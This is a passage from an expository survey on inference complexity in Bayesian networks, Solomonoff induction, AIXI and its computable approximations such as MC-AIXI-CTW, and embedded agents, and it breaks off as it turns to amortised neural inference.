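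The next step is to eliminate the blackout. With a storm, the probability of a cancellation is 0.5 × 0.84 + 0.5 × 0.26 = 0.55. Without one, it is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.14 = 0.207. Multiplying by the prior probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 gives 0.11 and 0.1656. The posterior probability of a storm is therefore 0.11 / (0.11 + 0.1656), or about 0.40, twice the prior.

The method saves almost no computation with four variables, but it saves a lot in a chain of 30 yes-or-no variables where each depends only on the one before. Finding the probability of the last variable by listing every combination of the others means adding about 537 million terms, while eliminating the variables from the start of the chain takes 116 multiplications.

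### Treewidth

The order of elimination affects how large the tables become. Suppose one cause has 20 yes-or-no effects, and you want the probability of one effect. Eliminating the cause first produces a table over all 20 effects, with 1,048,576 entries. If you eliminate the other effects first, no new table has more than two entries.

Treewidth measures how large the tables must become under the best elimination order. *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, 2010) defines it on the moralised graph, which joins every pair of parents that share a child and ignores the direction of the arrows. The paper's definition uses a tree of overlapping groups of variables, but an equivalent one uses the elimination order. Eliminating a variable joins all its remaining neighbours to one another, since they now share a table.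 The width of an order is the largest number of remaining neighbours that any variable has when it is eliminated, and the treewidth is the smallest width of any order. The storm network has treewidth 2, and a chain has treewidth 1.

Eliminating a variable with $w$ neighbours means filling a table over $w+1$ variables. If each variable has $d$ possible values, the table has $d^{\,w+1}$ entries, so the running time is exponential in the treewidth. For yes-or-no variables, a width of 10 gives 2,048 entries and a width of 30 gives about two billion. The number of variables affects the running time far less. As *Bayesian Networks and Proof-Nets* (2024) explains, a related method that passes messages along a tree of groups of variables finds the probabilities of all $n$ variables in two passes, in time proportional to $n$ for a fixed width.

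Limiting the number of parents per variable, as network builders are usually advised to do, is helpful but does not guarantee a low treewidth. In a square grid where each variable depends on its neighbours above and to the left, no variable has more than two parents, but a 30 by 30 grid has a treewidth of 30. *Phase Transition of Tractability in Constraint Satisfaction and Bayesian Network Inference* (2012) shows that the treewidth of random networks stops being bounded while they still have few connections.

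Finding the treewidth is NP-hard, according to *Advances in Learning Bayesian Networks of Bounded Treewidth* (2014). Programs estimate it with simple rules instead, such as always eliminating the variable with the fewest neighbours. Using such rules, Heng, Hu and Sun (2026), in *Decomposition for Bayesian Networks*, estimated treewidths from 3 for a network of 20 variables to 10 or 11 for one of 441. *Hypertree Decompositions Revisited for PGMs* (2018) lists a treewidth of 9 for Munin, a medical network with 1,041 variables, and 16 for Link, a genetic network with 724. Inference in many networks that describe real systems is much easier than their size suggests.

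### What the hardness theorems rule out

In 1990, Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in arbitrary Bayesian networks is NP-hard. Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that this is essentially because a network can encode satisfiability. The encoding represents each logical variable as a fair coin, gives each clause a node that is "yes" when the coins satisfy the clause, and links these nodes in a chain whose last node is "yes" only if every clause holds. The last node has a positive probability of being "yes" exactly when the formula has a solution, so even deciding whether a probability is zero is NP-hard.

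The exact probability of the last node also gives the number of solutions, so exact inference is #P-hard. *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* (Roth, 1993; journal version 1996) proves that counting solutions stays intractable for very restricted formulas. For example, setting every variable to true satisfies any formula without negation, but counting all of its solutions is hard. For most of the restricted classes Roth studied, even approximating the count is intractable.

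Huggins reports that Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that approximate inference is NP-hard, whether the answer must lie within $\varepsilon$ of the true probability $p$ (absolute error) or between $p/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $p(1+\varepsilon)$ (relative error). No polynomial-time randomised algorithm can reliably find either approximation unless such algorithms exist for every problem in NP. The textbook chapter *9.4 Probabilistic Inference* states that the absolute version is hard for any error below 0.5. An agent that always answers 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5, so in the worst case no efficient method can guarantee a smaller error than this uninformative answer.

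For absolute error, the difficulty comes from the evidence. Without evidence, an agent can simulate the network from causes to effects and count how often an event occurs. About 18,500 simulations put the estimate within 0.01 of the truth with 95% probability, whatever the network's size. Dagum and Luby (1997) note in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* that a single observed variable is enough to make the problem NP-hard. They add that this result concerns networks that may contain conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to zero. For networks without such extremes, they constructed an efficient randomised algorithm.

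Their condition limits how much a variable's parents can change the probability of any of its values. In the storm network, the largest change is a factor of nine, from 0.1 to 0.9. A logical clause changes a probability from 0 to 1, so the ratio is infinite. Huggins concludes that determinism makes efficient inference difficult. The condition helps most when there are few observations, because many mildly informative ones can together be as decisive as a logical rule. Other ways of relaxing the problem also fail to make it easy, according to *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations*.

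All these results leave open whether some cleverer algorithm could handle networks of high treewidth. Kwisthout and colleagues showed that no general one can, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This conjecture, which is stronger than the one that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, holds that satisfiability with three variables per clause takes exponential time. Under it, no algorithm that accepts arbitrary networks runs in time

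$$f(G)\cdot \|B\|^{\,o(w/\log w)},$$

where $\|B\|$ is the length of the network's description, $w$ is the treewidth of its moralised graph $G$, and $f$ is any computable function. The exponent of the network's size must therefore grow almost in proportion to the treewidth. Variable elimination comes close to this limit. Its tables have $d^{\,w+1}$ entries, and $d$ can grow with the length of the description if the variables have many values.

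To prove this, they turned a set of constraints, each on two variables, into a network whose last node can be "yes" only if some assignment satisfies every constraint. They joined the constraints along a tree, which adds at most three to the treewidth. Making every constraint a parent of the last node would have raised it far more.

Their theorem concerns algorithms that accept every network, and they point out that special classes of high treewidth may still be easy. For example, when each variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus normally distributed noise, solving a system of linear equations gives the exact posterior in roughly $n^3$ steps, whatever the treewidth. Memory may be a limit as well as time. *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference* (Bodlaender, Donselaar and Kwisthout, 2022) gives evidence, based on a recent conjecture, that deterministic algorithms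 need memory exponential in the treewidth.

### Learning the tables and the graph

If an agent knows the graph and has complete records, it can learn the tables by counting. To estimate the chance of a blackout during a storm, it divides the number of stormy days with a blackout by the number of stormy days. These estimates will be uncertain, and the agent can carry that uncertainty through to its answers. For networks of constant treewidth, *Variance Computation for Weighted Model Counting with Knowledge Compilation Approach* (2026) gives a polynomial-time method for computing the variance of a probability when the table entries are uncertain. Other researchers put intervals in the tables or replace the graph with a program.

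Learning the graph is much harder. Ten variables already allow about $4 \times 10^{18}$ graphs without cycles. A common approach scores graphs in proportion to their posterior probability and searches for a high-scoring one. *Learning Bayesian Networks is NP-Complete* (Chickering, 1996) shows that deciding whether any graph with at most $K$ parents per variable reaches a given score is NP-complete for every $K$ above one. If each variable may have at most one parent, a polynomial-time algorithm finds the best graph.

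Chickering's proof uses a dataset with a single record, but more data does not make the search easy in general. Chickering, Heckerman and Meek (2004), in *Large-Sample Learning of Bayesian Networks is NP-Hard*, proved that the search remains NP-hard with a very large dataset and a score that favours the simplest graph able to represent the true distribution.

An agent could restrict its search to graphs of low treewidth, so that inference is tractable in any network it learns. This search is also NP-hard. *Advances in Learning Bayesian Networks of Bounded Treewidth* reports that, without the restriction, the algorithms with the best worst-case running time find an optimal graph on $n$ variables in roughly $2^n$ time, while an exact algorithm with the restriction takes roughly $3^n$ time, multiplied by a power of $n$ that rises with the permitted treewidth. At 30 variables, $2^n$ is about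 a billion and $3^n$ about 200 trillion. Larger problems generally require a heuristic search that may miss the best graph.

### Sampling and variational approximation

When the tables become too large, an agent can estimate probabilities from random samples. The simplest method simulates the whole network and discards every run that contradicts the evidence. In the storm example, it keeps the 28% of runs in which the railway cancels the train. With 20 independent observations, each with a probability of one half, it would keep about one run in a million.

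Markov chain Monte Carlo methods avoid this waste by starting from a combination that fits the evidence and changing it step by step. Gibbs sampling, for example, redraws one variable at a time from its distribution given the current values of the others. Under mild conditions, the long-run frequencies match the posterior, but the agent usually cannot tell how long a run it needs. Suppose two variables are each equally likely to be "yes" or "no" and agree 99.9% of the time. Once both are "yes", each redraw has a one in a thousand chance of breaking the agreement, so a short run may suggest that both are always "yes". If the two variables must always agree, the sampler never leaves its starting state.

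Variational methods replace sampling with optimisation. The agent picks a family of simple distributions and looks for the member $q$ closest to the posterior. For evidence $e$ and unobserved variables $z$,

$$\ln P(e) = E_q\!\left[\ln\frac{P(z,e)}{q(z)}\right] + D\big(q \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid e)\big).$$

The left side does not depend on $q$, so raising the first term on the right lowers the second, the relative entropy from $q$ to the posterior. The agent can compute the first term from the network's tables without knowing the posterior, which makes the method practical.

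Variational inference can leave an error that more computing time may not remove. The simplest family of approximations, called mean field, treats all variables as independent. For the two variables that must agree exactly, any independent distribution that leaves both uncertain gives some probability to disagreement. The posterior rules out disagreement, so the distribution's relative entropy to the posterior is infinite. The best mean-field answer therefore puts all its probability on both being "yes" or all of it on both being "no", although the true probability of each outcome is one half.

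Loopy belief propagation, another widely used shortcut, applies the message-passing method for trees to graphs with cycles. On these graphs the messages may never converge, and even if they do, the computed probabilities may be wrong.

### Exact and approximate inference in 2025 and 2026

On many standard networks, exact inference is now so fast that approximating it is not worthwhile. *Trail-Weighted Influence Scores for Approximate Outcome Prediction in Bayesian Networks* (2026) tested ignoring half of the evidence to save time. On seven networks, this shortened exact inference by only 0.1 to 4.7 milliseconds per query. Choosing which evidence to keep took longer than the time saved on six networks and about as long on the seventh. Exact inference was fast partly because the software already discarded variables that could not affect the answer.

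Heng and colleagues used a similar idea on Pathfinder, a network with 109 variables and 195 arrows. They divided the network into parts and removed the parts irrelevant to each query. For queries about two variables, their method was about 13 times as fast as the standard tree method. For queries about 25 variables, the two methods took almost the same time. The answer to such a query is a distribution over 25 yes-or-no variables, which has about 34 million entries.

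Exact inference on large networks can still be slow. *Fast Parallel Exact Inference on Bayesian Networks* (2022) reports that a task on Munin4, a network with more than 1,000 variables, took almost three days in one existing program, three to six hours in earlier parallel programs, and under an hour in a new parallel program. Approximation can handle denser problems of similar size. In *OpenForge* (2024), loopy belief propagation took 33.4 seconds on a graphics processor and 72.1 seconds on an ordinary one for a model with over 1,000 variables and 20,000 local tables.

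An inference method's speed indicates little about its accuracy. *In-Context Graphical Inference* (Cheng, Dai and Sun, 2026) measures accuracy on problems from a 2022 inference competition. The paper's own method trains a neural network to imitate variable elimination, using compressed tables in place of the exponentially large ones. The table shows errors in single-variable probabilities, averaged over four families of problems.

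| Method | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Mean field | 0.173 | 0.560 |
| Loopy belief propagation | 0.077 | 0.321 |
| Belief propagation with learned neural updates | 0.041 | 0.174 |
| Learned variable elimination | 0.020 | 0.069 |

An error of 0.321 could turn a probability of 0.5 into 0.82, though an average error of 0.077 may seem tolerable. The methods differed most on spin glasses, physical models in which many magnets pull one another in conflicting directions. With 500 magnets at a low temperature, loopy belief propagation never converged, while the learned method had an average error of 0.048. With 1,000 magnets at an even lower temperature, the learned method's average error rose to 0.080. Cheng and colleagues describe the method as a learned heuristic and do not claim that it overcomes the hardness of the general problem.

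An agent also has to choose an action, which can be hard even when inference takes little computation. *Exact Greedy Influence Maximization in Linear Time on Bounded-Treewidth Graphs* (2026) studies which people to tell first so that a message spreads as widely as possible through a social network. For a fixed treewidth, its algorithm computes the expected spread from any starting group exactly, in time proportional to the size of the network. It builds the group by repeatedly adding the person who increases the expected spread most, which does not always produce the best group.

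## Solomonoff induction, AIXI and their computable approximations

The designer of a Bayesian network chooses a fixed list of variables, and more data will not add an important one that the designer left out. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that avoids most such choices by treating every computer program as a hypothesis. AIXI, the ideal agent from which Kosoy's programme starts, combines this prior with planning. Neither is computable. The practical algorithms in this line of work shrink the set of programs until sums over it are easy to compute.

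### A prior over all programs

A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can run any program. Suppose it reads its program from a tape of fair coin flips. Solomonoff's prior probability for a string of bits $x$ is the probability that the machine's output starts with $x$. The flips spell out a particular program $p$ of $\ell(p)$ bits with probability $2^{-\ell(p)}$, so Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, writes the prior as

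$$\xi(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

The sum runs over the programs whose output on the machine $U$ begins with $x$. Each extra bit halves a program's weight.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, $K(x)$, is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million, because no program much shorter than the record can print it. The shortest program alone contributes $2^{-K(x)}$ to the string's prior probability, so simple strings start with a high probability.

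The prior also covers random processes, because it is equivalent to a weighted average that includes every probability distribution a program can compute, with a weight of roughly $2^{-K(\mu)}$ for a distribution $\mu$. The average therefore includes a coin with a 0.65 chance of heads, which takes only a few bits to describe. It also includes the sequence of one head, two tails, four heads and so on. An agent that considers only fixed biases stays wrong for longer with each block of that sequence, but Solomonoff's predictor eventually forecasts the switches as well.

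### Why the total error is finite

If a 1,000-bit program prints an infinite sequence, that program alone ensures that every opening stretch of the sequence has a prior probability of at least $2^{-1000}$. This prior probability equals the product of the probabilities that the predictor gave to each correct bit in turn. Whenever the predictor gives the correct bit a probability of 0.5 or less, the product at least halves. Because the product never falls below $2^{-1000}$, this can happen at most 1,000 times, however long the sequence continues.

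For a sequence drawn from a computable distribution $\mu$, Hutter gives Solomonoff's bound on the squared difference between the predictor's forecasts and the true probabilities:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} E_\mu\Big[\big(\xi(0\mid x_{<t})-\mu(0\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big] \le \tfrac12 \ln 2\cdot K(\mu) + c.$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the bits before step $t$, and $c$ is a constant that does not depend on $\mu$. The argument resembles the one for a single program. The mixture contains $\mu$ with a weight of about $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so it assigns the data at least that fraction of the probability that $\mu$ assigns them. The relative entropy from $\mu$ to the mixture over the whole sequence is then at most about $K(\mu)\ln 2$. This total is the sum of the relative entropies of the individual forecasts, each of which is at least twice the squared error. Since the total is finite, the errors shrink to zero.

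The expected number of extra mistakes is also small. Suppose $K(\mu)$ is 1,000 bits and someone who knows $\mu$ would still make a million mistakes on average because of chance. By another of Hutter's bounds, Solomonoff's predictor would make at most about 54,000 more on average. These results show that the predictor needs little data, but they put no limit on its computing time.

### Adding actions

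In AIXI, each hypothesis is a program $q$ that reads the agent's actions and outputs observations and rewards. The agent follows the Bayes-optimal policy for the resulting prior. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, define its action at step $t$, looking $m$ steps ahead, as

$$a_t^* = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{o_t r_t}\cdots\max_{a_{t+m}}\sum_{o_{t+m}r_{t+m}}\big[r_t+\cdots+r_{t+m}\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_{t+m})=o_1r_1\ldots o_{t+m}r_{t+m}}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

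The equation is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum weights each possible future by adding up the programs that fit the past and would produce that future. The bracket is the future's total reward. The operations on the left alternate between averaging over what the environment might return and choosing the best action in response, a calculation called expectimax. Because later choices depend on later observations, the agent will explore whenever the expected gain in reward from the information exceeds the reward it gives up to get it.

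Planning would take a lot of computation even if the forecasts took none, because the number of possible futures grows exponentially with $m$, as it did for the bird with three levers.

Hutter deliberately separated the amount of data an agent needs from its computing time. One of his examples is a message encrypted with RSA, a widely used public-key cipher. A short program can decrypt it from the public key by searching for the key's prime factors, so AIXI has very little to learn. That program could take impractically long to run, but this doesn't affect how much data AIXI needs.

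### What no program can compute

A program can approximate the prior probability $\xi(x)$ of a string $x$ from below by running all programs in parallel and adding $2^{-\ell(p)}$ whenever a program $p$ of length $\ell(p)$ finishes printing $x$. The total rises towards $\xi(x)$, but there is no general way to know how many of the programs still running will eventually print $x$.

A forecast is the ratio of two such totals, so its estimate can rise or fall as the calculation continues. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, show that the forecast is limit computable, meaning that some program produces guesses that converge to the right value, although nobody can tell how close the current guess is.

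No program can compute the mixture's forecasts exactly. If one could, another program could call it at each step and print the bit with the lower forecast probability. Each printed bit would have a forecast probability of at most 0.5, so the mixture would give the first $t$ bits a probability of at most $2^{-t}$. But the mixture includes the program that prints this sequence, so that probability can never fall below some positive number that doesn't depend on $t$. This is a contradiction, because $2^{-t}$ is smaller than that number once $t$ is large enough.

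A similar construction shows that AIXI is incomputable. Suppose that a program computed AIXI's actions. An environment could run that program and give no reward while the agent took the computed actions, then give a reward of 1 at every step after the agent first deviated. AIXI would learn to expect almost no reward from following its own policy. Since this environment has some fixed positive weight $w$ in the prior and always remains consistent with what the agent sees, deviating would be worth at least $w$. AIXI would therefore eventually deviate, contradicting the assumption that the program computed its actions. Leike and Hutter show in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) that this argument works for every universal machine.

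Leike and Hutter also identify two obstacles to approaching AIXI in the limit. First, if two actions have the same value, estimates of those values may converge without ever showing that they are equal. Leike and Hutter avoid this problem by accepting any policy whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Second, AIXI's original definition for an infinite future counts rewards only in histories that never end, and checking that condition requires more than limit computation. They instead count every reward the agent receives, whether or not the history continues.

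| Quantity | What a program can do |
|---|---|
| Prior probability of a string | Approach it from below |
| Forecast of the next bit | Produce guesses that converge to it |
| AIXI's exact policy | Cannot compute it for any universal machine |
| A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, counting all rewards | Produce guesses that converge to one |

Leike and Hutter consider limit computability the minimum requirement for an ideal that is meant to guide practice. It is still a weak property for an agent that has to act now, because the current guess may be far from the final one.

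### The choice of universal machine

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, but this matters little for prediction. A program for one machine also runs on another if an interpreter precedes it, so switching machines changes every Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant. If the interpreter is 500 bits long, the predictor may make 500 more wrong predictions before it learns the sequence.

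*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no comparable guarantee holds for AIXI, although Hutter had expected it to be universally optimal in a similar sense. A "dogmatic prior" can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy, however foolish. Leike and Hutter construct this prior by adding an environment to an ordinary universal mixture. The added environment behaves exactly like the mixture as long as the agent follows the chosen policy, but gives zero reward forever if the agent departs from it.

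Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the added environment has 100 times the weight of the original mixture. While the agent follows the policy, both give the same forecasts, so no observation changes their relative weights. Departing from the policy earns no reward with probability 100/101 and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected reward is less than 0.01. The agent therefore follows the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. Its forecasts of what it sees may all be accurate, like those of the bird that never touches the third lever.

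The "indifference prior" makes every policy optimal for an agent that cares only about its first $m$ steps. The universal machine that defines the prior reads $m$ extra random bits at the start of each program, and each bit determines whether one of the agent's actions is flipped before it reaches the environment. If the actions are 0 and 1, the environment receives either one with equal probability whatever the agent does, so the agent's choices have no effect on its expected reward.

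These machines are artificial. Leike and Hutter concede that the indifference prior uses an unnatural machine, whose shortest program is longer than the agent's lifetime, and that the prior stops working if the lifetime increases. But nobody has found a convincing definition of a natural universal machine, so the theory has no principled way to exclude machines like these. AIXI had also been claimed to be Pareto optimal, which means that no policy does at least as well in every environment and better in one. Leike and Hutter undermine this claim as an argument for AIXI by showing that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

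Extra exploration can correct a bad prior. The agent BayesExp, for example, spends some periods seeking information instead of reward, and its average performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment. This standard compares the agent with the best it could do from its current situation, so an agent that has explored its way into a trap can still meet it.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes Universal AI, the theory built around AIXI, as the endpoint of machine intelligence and as theoretically well understood. That description fits Solomonoff induction, the predictor, better than AIXI, the agent, because AIXI's behaviour can depend entirely on the choice of universal Turing machine, which the theory does not specify.

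### AIXItl

Hutter's first computable version of AIXI limits programs to a length of $l$ bits and a running time of $t$ steps per cycle. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of its expected reward. Hutter admits only programs with a formal proof that their estimates never exceed the expected reward calculated from the universal mixture.

Before its first action, the agent checks every string of length up to a chosen $l_P$ to see whether it proves that some program never overestimates its future reward. In every cycle, the agent runs each program admitted by this check for $t$ steps and takes the action of the program with the highest estimate. The agent's own estimate is always at least as high as that of any single program that is within the length and time limits and has such a proof of length at most $l_P$.

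The preparation takes on the order of $l_P^2\cdot 2^{l_P}$ steps, and each cycle takes on the order of $t\cdot 2^l$. If $l$ is 100 bits, about twelve characters of text, one cycle may require running $2^{100}$ programs, which no machine could finish. The preparation takes even longer, because a proof about a program is normally much longer than the program.

Because of its proof requirement, AIXItl ignores programs that act well but cannot justify their actions in the time allowed. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a "Gödel prior" that prevents AIXItl from taking any action.

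### Context tree weighting

Veness and colleagues made a more drastic cut. Their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces the set of all programs with prediction suffix trees, which forecast the next bit from at most the last $D$ bits. A tree may look only at the last bit in some situations and further back in others. At the end of each branch is a probability for the next bit, which the agent learns by counting. After $a$ zeros and $b$ ones in a given context, the estimated probability of a one is

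$$\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}.$$

Multiplying these estimates as the data arrive gives $P_{KT}(a,b)$, the probability of all the bits seen in that context. KT stands for Krichevsky and Trofimov, who introduced the estimator.

There are 26 possible trees of depth at most three, 458,330 of depth at most five and about 210 billion of depth at most six. The agent averages over all of them with a prior that favours smaller trees. Context tree weighting does this without listing them. It stores counts for every context $n$ of up to $D$ bits and combines them with the recursion

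$$P_w^n = \begin{cases} P_{KT}(a_n,b_n) & \text{if } n \text{ has the full } D \text{ bits,}\\[2pt] \tfrac12 P_{KT}(a_n,b_n) + \tfrac12 P_w^{n0}\,P_w^{n1} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The first term in the second line treats $n$ as a leaf. The other term splits $n$ on the preceding bit into the contexts $n0$ and $n1$.

For the string 0101010 with $D=1$, the first 0 serves only as context, which leaves six bits to predict. There are two trees, one that ignores the previous bit and one that uses it, and each has a prior weight of one half.

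The tree that ignores the previous bit counts three zeros and three ones. Its estimates for the bits that occurred were 1/2, 1/4, 1/2, 3/8, 1/2 and 5/12, and their product is about 0.0049. The other tree keeps separate counts for each value of the previous bit. A 1 followed a 0 three times, with estimates of 1/2, 3/4 and 5/6, whose product is 0.3125. A 0 followed a 1 three times, which gives the same product. This tree therefore gives the whole string a probability of 0.3125 × 0.3125, or about 0.0977.

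The recursion gives ½ × 0.0049 + ½ × 0.0977, or about 0.051. The second tree assigns the data about 20 times the probability that the first does, so its posterior weight is about 20/21. It gives a probability of 0.875 that the next bit is a 1, while the first tree gives 0.5. The posterior predictive probability of a 1 is therefore 20/21 × 0.875 + 1/21 × 0.5, or about 0.86.

For deeper trees, the algorithm saves computation by replacing a sum over every pair of subtrees with a product of two sums, as variable elimination does in a Bayesian network. Each new bit changes only the $D+1$ contexts that end at that point in the string, so the time per update grows in proportion to $D$, although the number of trees grows doubly exponentially. The result is the exact Bayesian average, so generality is lost only through the choice of hypothesis class.

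To use this in an agent, Veness and colleagues encode observations and rewards as bits and keep a separate context tree for each bit position. The contexts include actions, but the agent does not predict them. If the true environment fits trees within the depth limit, a version of Solomonoff's bound still holds. In this bound, the length of the trees' description replaces $K(\mu)$, and each branch adds a term that grows with the logarithm of the amount of data, because the agent must estimate a probability there. The average error per step still tends to zero.

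### Planning by simulated futures

For planning, the agent samples futures instead of summing over all of them. Starting from its current history, it repeatedly simulates a path to the horizon, drawing each observation and reward from its context trees. It keeps a search tree of the histories it has simulated and, for each action $a$ after a history $h$, the average reward that followed, $\hat V(ha)$. At histories already in the search tree, it picks the action with the highest value of

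$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)} + C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}.$$

The first term is larger for actions that have done well, and is rescaled by the remaining steps $m$ and the range of rewards from $\alpha$ to $\beta$. The second is larger for actions the agent has seldom simulated. Here $T$ counts visits, and the constant $C$ sets the weight of the second term. When the path leaves the search tree, the agent adds one new history to the tree and chooses random actions from there to the horizon. It then updates the averages along the path.

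With enough simulations, the averages converge to the values a full expectimax calculation would give. The agent can also stop simulating at any time and take the action that looks best so far.

### Test results from 2010

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on small problems whose rules it had to learn from experience. In Tiger, the agent faces two doors, one hiding gold and the other a tiger. It loses 1 point each time it listens for the tiger, and it hears the correct position 85 percent of the time. It gains 10 points for opening the door to the gold and loses 100 for opening the door to the tiger. In Extended Tiger, it must be sitting to listen and standing to open a door. Kuhn poker uses three cards, and the opponent plays an equilibrium strategy, so the agent can win at most 1/18 of a point per round on average.

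The table shows the resources the agent used to reach near-optimal play on a workstation of the time. Each problem has its own reward scale.

| Problem | Steps of experience | Simulations per action | Search time per action | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 s | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 |
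| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 s | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 s | 0.60 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 s | 0.06 |

The agent matched or beat two earlier general-purpose learners, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on all of these problems. Replacing its search tree with a simpler method, which compares only the options for the next action and then plays randomly, reduced the score in Extended Tiger from 3.97 to −0.97 but reduced no other score by more than 0.05. The researchers suggest that in these problems an accurate model mattered more than planning several steps ahead.

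The largest test was a version of Pac-Man with about $10^{60}$ states. The agent could see only in straight lines and smell only nearby food. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but it did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

Half a million moves is a lot of experience for tic-tac-toe against an opponent who plays at random. The agent learns a separate probability for each context, so it often can't apply what it learns about one position to a similar one. Veness and colleagues wrote that it would be unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound.

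The approximation also gives up AIXI's way of exploring. The search planned only 2 to 12 steps ahead, so it could not account for information that would become useful later. During training, the researchers made the agent act randomly, nearly always at first and then less and less often. They argue that in environments that always allow recovery from mistakes, the agent's long-run average reward should approach the best possible, but they admit that the argument is not completely rigorous.

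Some later researchers train neural networks on the output of universal Turing machines so that the networks approximate Solomonoff's predictions. Others have the agent predict its own actions as well as its observations, as in a 2023 version of AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds on that version to develop a theory of several agents learning together.

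### Agents missing from their own hypothesis class

Suppose two copies of MC-AIXI-CTW play rock-paper-scissors against each other. Each copy's next move depends on counts from the whole game, so no fixed tree of limited depth can describe it. Both agents therefore face an environment outside their hypothesis class, and their guarantees no longer apply.

AIXI considers every computable environment, but it has the same problem because an environment that contains another AIXI is not computable. Allowing more computation does not solve this, because an agent that considers every environment up to some level of complexity is usually more complex than that level. In game theory, an agent's prior has a grain of truth if it gives positive weight to the other players' actual behavior. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large hypothesis class that still contains the agents that reason with it.

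Reflective oracles, which Fallenstein and others constructed in 2015, provide a solution in theory. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can consult it. Given a program and a number $q$, it answers yes if the program outputs 1 with probability above $q$, and no if the probability is below $q$. If the probability is exactly $q$, it may answer at random.

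The random answers prevent a contradiction. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with a probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Either answer, given with certainty, would be wrong. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, which is the case in which the oracle may answer randomly. A fixed-point theorem shows that a single oracle can answer all such questions consistently.

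Suppose the hypothesis class contains every environment that a program with access to a reflective oracle can simulate. The best policy for a prior over this class requires comparing the values of actions. The oracle can make these comparisons, breaking exact ties at random. A program with access to the oracle can therefore run an agent that follows this policy, so the class includes environments that contain other such agents. However, no ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle. Some reflective oracles are limit computable, so a program can approximate one, but with no way to tell how close the approximation is.

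Meulemans and colleagues go further, using reflective oracles to include the agent itself in its hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, which determines the agent's own actions as well as everything it observes. The researchers prove that their prior has a grain of truth while still covering every computable universe. The agents' forecasts then converge to the truth, even though each agent's environment keeps changing as the others learn.

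An agent that forecasts its own actions can treat them as evidence about agents like itself. Suppose two identical agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. An agent that treats the other's choice as fixed will defect, because defecting gets it 2 more points if the other cooperates and 1 more if the other defects. An agent that expects its copy to make the same choice as it does will cooperate, because it expects 3 points from cooperating and 1 from defecting.

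Philosophers disagree about whether this is rational. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that gives the best evidence of a good outcome, while causal decision theory counts only what the action causes. Meulemans and colleagues defend the evidential view for agents that are part of the world they predict. They also show that a prior favouring short programs builds in some correlation between an agent and its environment, because a universe containing two similar agents has a shorter description than one containing two unrelated agents.

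The agents provably converge to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is close to the best according to its own beliefs. The policy may not actually be close to the best because, as with AIXI, an agent's beliefs about actions it never takes can remain wrong.

A real agent inside the world has no oracle and much less memory than its surroundings. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) models such an agent as a small machine running inside an unbounded environment such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that can carry out any computation. However large the agent is, it can never hold a complete model of its environment, so the paper rewards it for continuing to learn. The reward is based on how much better the agent predicts its own future experience than a copy that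 has stopped learning. In the experiments, deep nonlinear networks struggled to sustain this advantage, while deep linear networks did better as they grew larger.

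## Neural networks trained to predict as a Bayesian would

Context tree weighting can compute an exact Bayesian average because its hypothesis class makes the sum easy. Another approach, called amortised inference, keeps a richer class and trains a neural network to give the forecast that the Bayesian average would give. Training takes a lot of computation but happens only once, and each later forecast needs a single pass through the network.

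### Why training on samples leads to Bayes' rule

A training program draws a hypothesis from the prior, generates a few observations from it, and shows the network all but the last. The network outputs a probability $q(y)$ for each possible value $y$ of the missing observation. Its log loss is $-\ln q(y)$ for the value that occurred, so the loss is large if the network gave that value a low probability. The program adjusts the network slightly to reduce the loss, then repeats this with a new hypothesis, often millions of times.

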